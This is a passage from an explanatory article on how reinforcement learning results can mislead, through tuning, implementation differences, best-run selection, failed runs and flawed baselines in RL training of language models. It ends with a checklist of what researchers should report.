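FOCOPS scored 50.3 in the same experiment. It beat all three methods by at least 16 points when they used the default clip, and lost to all three by about 31 when they used a clip of 0.1. Safety costs stayed within one point of the limit of 25, so the higher rewards didn't come from ignoring safety. Three runs are few, but all three methods improved by about 50 points with the clip of 0.1.

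This doesn't show that FOCOPS is worse, because FOCOPS also has hyperparameters that can be tuned. In a separate, longer sweep, lowering one of them raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2. But *CRAX* kept the default clip for its main results, so FOCOPS's lead there on this task doesn't reliably show how the methods compare when each is well tuned.

### Different code under one name

Implementations of the same algorithm can differ in many details that the original paper never mentions. Janssens (2025), in *How Stable are Baselines*, compared PPO, TD3 and SAC in three widely used code libraries. Even with the same hyperparameters, some implementations of the same algorithm performed significantly differently. The ranking of the three algorithms mostly stayed the same across libraries, except when each library used its own default hyperparameters. Janssens ran each experiment only five times,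 so the study may have missed smaller differences.

Janssens also describes a larger study by Hundal and colleagues (2025), who ran five PPO implementations on 56 Atari games with the original hyperparameters. Three implementations beat the human reference score in half of the experiments, and the other two did so in less than 15%. A new algorithm could therefore look much better or worse than PPO depending on which implementation it is compared with.

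Similar final scores can also hide a difference in learning speed. *CRAX* trained a simulated four-legged robot with its own version of PPOLag and with another library's, ten times each. Both ended near a reward of 3,000, but one levelled off after about 1.0 million steps and the other after about 1.9 million. A comparison at 1 million steps would have shown a clear winner between two versions of the same algorithm. The physics simulators also differed, so the algorithm's code may explain only part of the delay.

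Running both algorithms in the same library, with as much shared code as possible, removes many of these differences. Researchers who have to use separate libraries should first check that the baseline reaches its published score.

### Different information

Two agents can also differ in the information they have. The 25-point lead of Reveron-Fonseca's network with memory was too large to be noise, but that network was also four times as large as the memoryless one it beat, and it could count steps. Episodes ended after 32 steps and the reward for success shrank with each step, so an agent that tracks the step count can better estimate how much reward to expect from its position.

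He then separated these differences and tested the agents on 64 new maps.

| Network | Success without the time step | Success with the time step |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 95.0% | not tested |
| Same network, memory erased at every step | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| No memory, same size | 65.1% | 91.7% |
| No memory, a quarter of the size | 61.9% | 90.7% |

On these maps, the small network trailed the one with memory by about 34 points. Making the small network larger gained about 3 points, and adding the time step gained another 27. That left the network with memory ahead by the 3.3 points described earlier, far below his margin of 15 points.

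An ablation removes one component to see how much it contributes. Erasing the agent's memory lowered the score by 28 points, with a drop in all 20 runs. Giving the time step to the network with erased memory restored about 24 of those points, so the agent was using its memory mostly to keep track of time. The ablation alone would have been misleading, because such a large and consistent drop looks like strong proof that the agent remembers what it has seen.

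Reveron-Fonseca planned the comparison with the equal-sized network that was given the time, and ran each network 20 times. Reveron-Fonseca added three other versions after seeing some of the results, and trained each of them ten times. All the results come from one small task designed so that time matters. A network that received the time step and the last four observations reached only 74.2%, although it had more information than the memoryless network that reached 91.7%. An agent has to learn to use its information, so a low score doesn't prove that the information was useless.

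### Keeping the best

Once the runs are finished, the researcher decides which ones to report. Suppose an algorithm's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The better of two runs is above their average by half the distance between them. That distance is 1.13σ on average, so the better run is expected to be 0.56σ above the true mean. The best run's expected lead over the true mean grows with the number of runs. The last row of the table uses a standard deviation of 1,200 points, as for DDPG on HalfCheetah.

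| Runs to choose from | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best run over the true mean | 0.56σ | 0.85σ | 1.16σ | 1.54σ | 1.87σ |
| On HalfCheetah | 680 | 1,020 | 1,400 | 1,850 | 2,240 |

Averaging the best five of ten runs is less extreme, but it still raises the mean by 0.74σ and makes the algorithm look more consistent than it is. If a researcher compares those five with five unselected runs of an equally good algorithm, Welch's test will find a significant difference about one time in five.

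Comparing algorithms by their best runs favours the one that trains more erratically, even when both are treated the same way. If two algorithms have the same mean score but standard deviations of 1,200 and 600, the first algorithm's best of five runs will be about 700 points higher on average.

*Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, reports average scores over three runs of 64%, 73% and 72% on three tests. Its best run scored 72%, 80% and 80%, so reporting only that run would have raised the results by 7 to 8 percentage points.

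A single run can also be favourable by accident. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a new training method beat its baseline by 1.0 point on first attempts at competition problems in the main experiment, but trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points with two other seeds. When the models had 256 attempts at each problem, the method led with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. The lead at 256 attempts is much more convincing, although the main experiment happened to use the most favourable seed for both measures. *LODESTAR* (2026) avoids relying on an unusually favourable run by using the median of its three runs for detailed tests.

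**Checkpoints** are copies of a network saved during training, and reporting the best one also means picking the highest of many noisy scores. As described earlier, this inflated the published score of CURL on Atari. Choosing a checkpoint doesn't inflate the reported score if that score comes from new episodes. Reveron-Fonseca chose each checkpoint on 32 maps and scored it on 64 others. *LODESTAR* instead always uses the last checkpoint.

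The choice of **environments** can also change which algorithm scores higher. In the main results of *CRAX*, FOCOPS earned more reward than P3O at the easiest level of the goal-reaching, block-pushing and robot-arm tasks. On three walking tasks, P3O earned at least seven times as much as FOCOPS. Either method could have looked clearly better in a paper with only three environments, even with accurate scores and valid tests.

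**Failed runs** are easy to leave out because there often seems to be a good reason. If an algorithm scores 100 in eight runs and crashes in the other two, its average is 80 when the crashes count as zero, but 100 when the researcher excludes them as technical problems. Whether to count a crash depends on its cause. If the algorithm's own numbers grew until the program stopped, the crash is a result. If the power went out, the researcher can repeat the run with the same seed. Two of Reveron-Fonseca's runs stopped because of a restart and a shortage of memory, and he repeated both with the same seeds and kept the partial output.

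Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the published record as the small fraction of runs that worked. This is one practitioner's impression, not a measurement, and readers can't check it while papers leave out failed runs.

### Reinforcement learning of language models

All of these problems have reappeared in work that uses reinforcement learning to improve language models' mathematical reasoning by rewarding correct final answers. Many papers report a single run because training is expensive. The usual test, the AIME competition, has only 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

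*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested published models under the same conditions. The table shows average scores over ten evaluations for a small model before reinforcement learning and for several versions that other teams had trained from it.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 22.3% |
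| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The Open-RS team reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, but the new evaluation found no significant improvement. Of the versions trained from the same starting model, only DeepScaleR was significantly better than the starting model across benchmarks. Repeated evaluations of the starting model on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so comparing single evaluations could easily have shown a large gain or loss.

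Reinforcement learning did significantly improve models that had not already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, so the results above don't show that it fails in general. For example, one 7-billion-parameter model rose from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an analysis of seven widely shared papers. In most of them, the reported score before training was well below what other evaluations found for the same model. One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that even random rewards improved a model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points. But it put the starting score at about 49%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. If the score after training is right, the gain over 64.3% is only about 6 points.

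That calculation may be too harsh. The analysis compared numbers from different papers and did not retest the trained models, whose weights were not available. A reader pointed out that a better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too, and the authors agreed that retesting everything would be ideal. But if a better prompt gives most of the same gain without training, the experiment is weak evidence that training improved the model's reasoning, even though the gain may well be real under the paper's own prompt.

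A follow-up also found errors in the baselines' training. The standard recipe is to train a model to imitate worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning. Several papers had reported that mixing the two stages works better. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this advantage to two bugs in the software for the imitation stage. One discarded most of each batch of training data before updating the model, and the other weighted the examples incorrectly. The mixed methods used different software, so the larger bug affected only their baselines.

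| Imitation stage alone | Average score over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3% |
| Weighting corrected | 49.1% |
| Missing data restored | 53.4% |
| Both corrected | 54.0% |
| Separate software without the bugs | 53.8% |

Each score is an average over three training runs. With both bugs, the standard deviation was only 0.8 points, so 48.3% would have looked like a reliable baseline in a significance test. Tuning mattered about as much. One of the papers had used different hyperparameters for its baseline, including a lower learning rate. These lowered the baseline's score by 5.5 points, and correcting them reduced the lead of the paper's mixed method over imitation alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

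With the bugs fixed, the standard recipe beat the best mixed method on mathematics by 3.8 points with one model and by 22.2 points with another. The 3.8-point lead is less certain because the mixed method's score came from its own paper, not a new evaluation. Limozin and colleagues retrained only two of the five mixed methods, once each. On tests outside mathematics, one mixed method's published score was still higher than the standard recipe's, 62.5% against 59.9%.

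### Test questions are not training runs

Papers on language models often report a confidence interval that accounts only for the choice of test questions. Like an interval computed from evaluation episodes, it describes one trained model and leaves out variation between training runs.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that variation between runs can add more uncertainty than the limited number of test questions. They trained models to reason in Greek by imitation, without reinforcement learning, and spent weeks trying to explain small differences between versions. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured. The usual interval for a test of that size was only ±3.4 points.

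Tests that account for different sources of uncertainty can give very different p-values. In *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), a new method for training models on images and text beat its baseline by 1.0 point with one seed and 0.7 with another. A test on all 21,342 answers gave p = 0.00027, while a paired t-test on the two differences gives p = 0.11. Only the t-test accounts for variation between training runs, and two pairs of runs are too few to settle whether the method would beat the baseline again. The paper warns that tests on single training runs compare specific models.

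Training runs don't always vary this much. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code, the standard deviation over three runs was at most about 0.5 points for a large model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a smaller one. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.2 points for an average over several benchmarks, but 5.1 for AIME alone. A standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate, but these values differ enough that researchers need to measure the variation in their own setting.

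When someone is choosing between two finished models, the choice of questions matters, not retraining. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) evaluated one model three times and found standard deviations below 0.5 points. It warns against using these deviations to compare models, because all three evaluations used the same questions.

### What to report

Most of this information costs nothing to publish, because the researcher already has it.

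| Report | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| The score of every run, and the rule for choosing checkpoints | Averages that hide failures, and scores that are the best of many |
| The number of training runs, separately from episodes or test questions | Treating evaluations of one trained agent as evidence about an algorithm |
| Each algorithm's tuning budget, search method and tuning seeds | A winner that had more tuning, or lucky seeds |
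| The code version and everything each agent observes | A gap that comes from the software or from extra information |
| The margin, the reason for it and when the researcher chose it | A margin picked to fit the results |
| All settings tried, including those left out | Favourable environments, and tests that no correction counted |
| Failed runs, their causes and the rule for repeating them | An unreliable algorithm that looks reliable |
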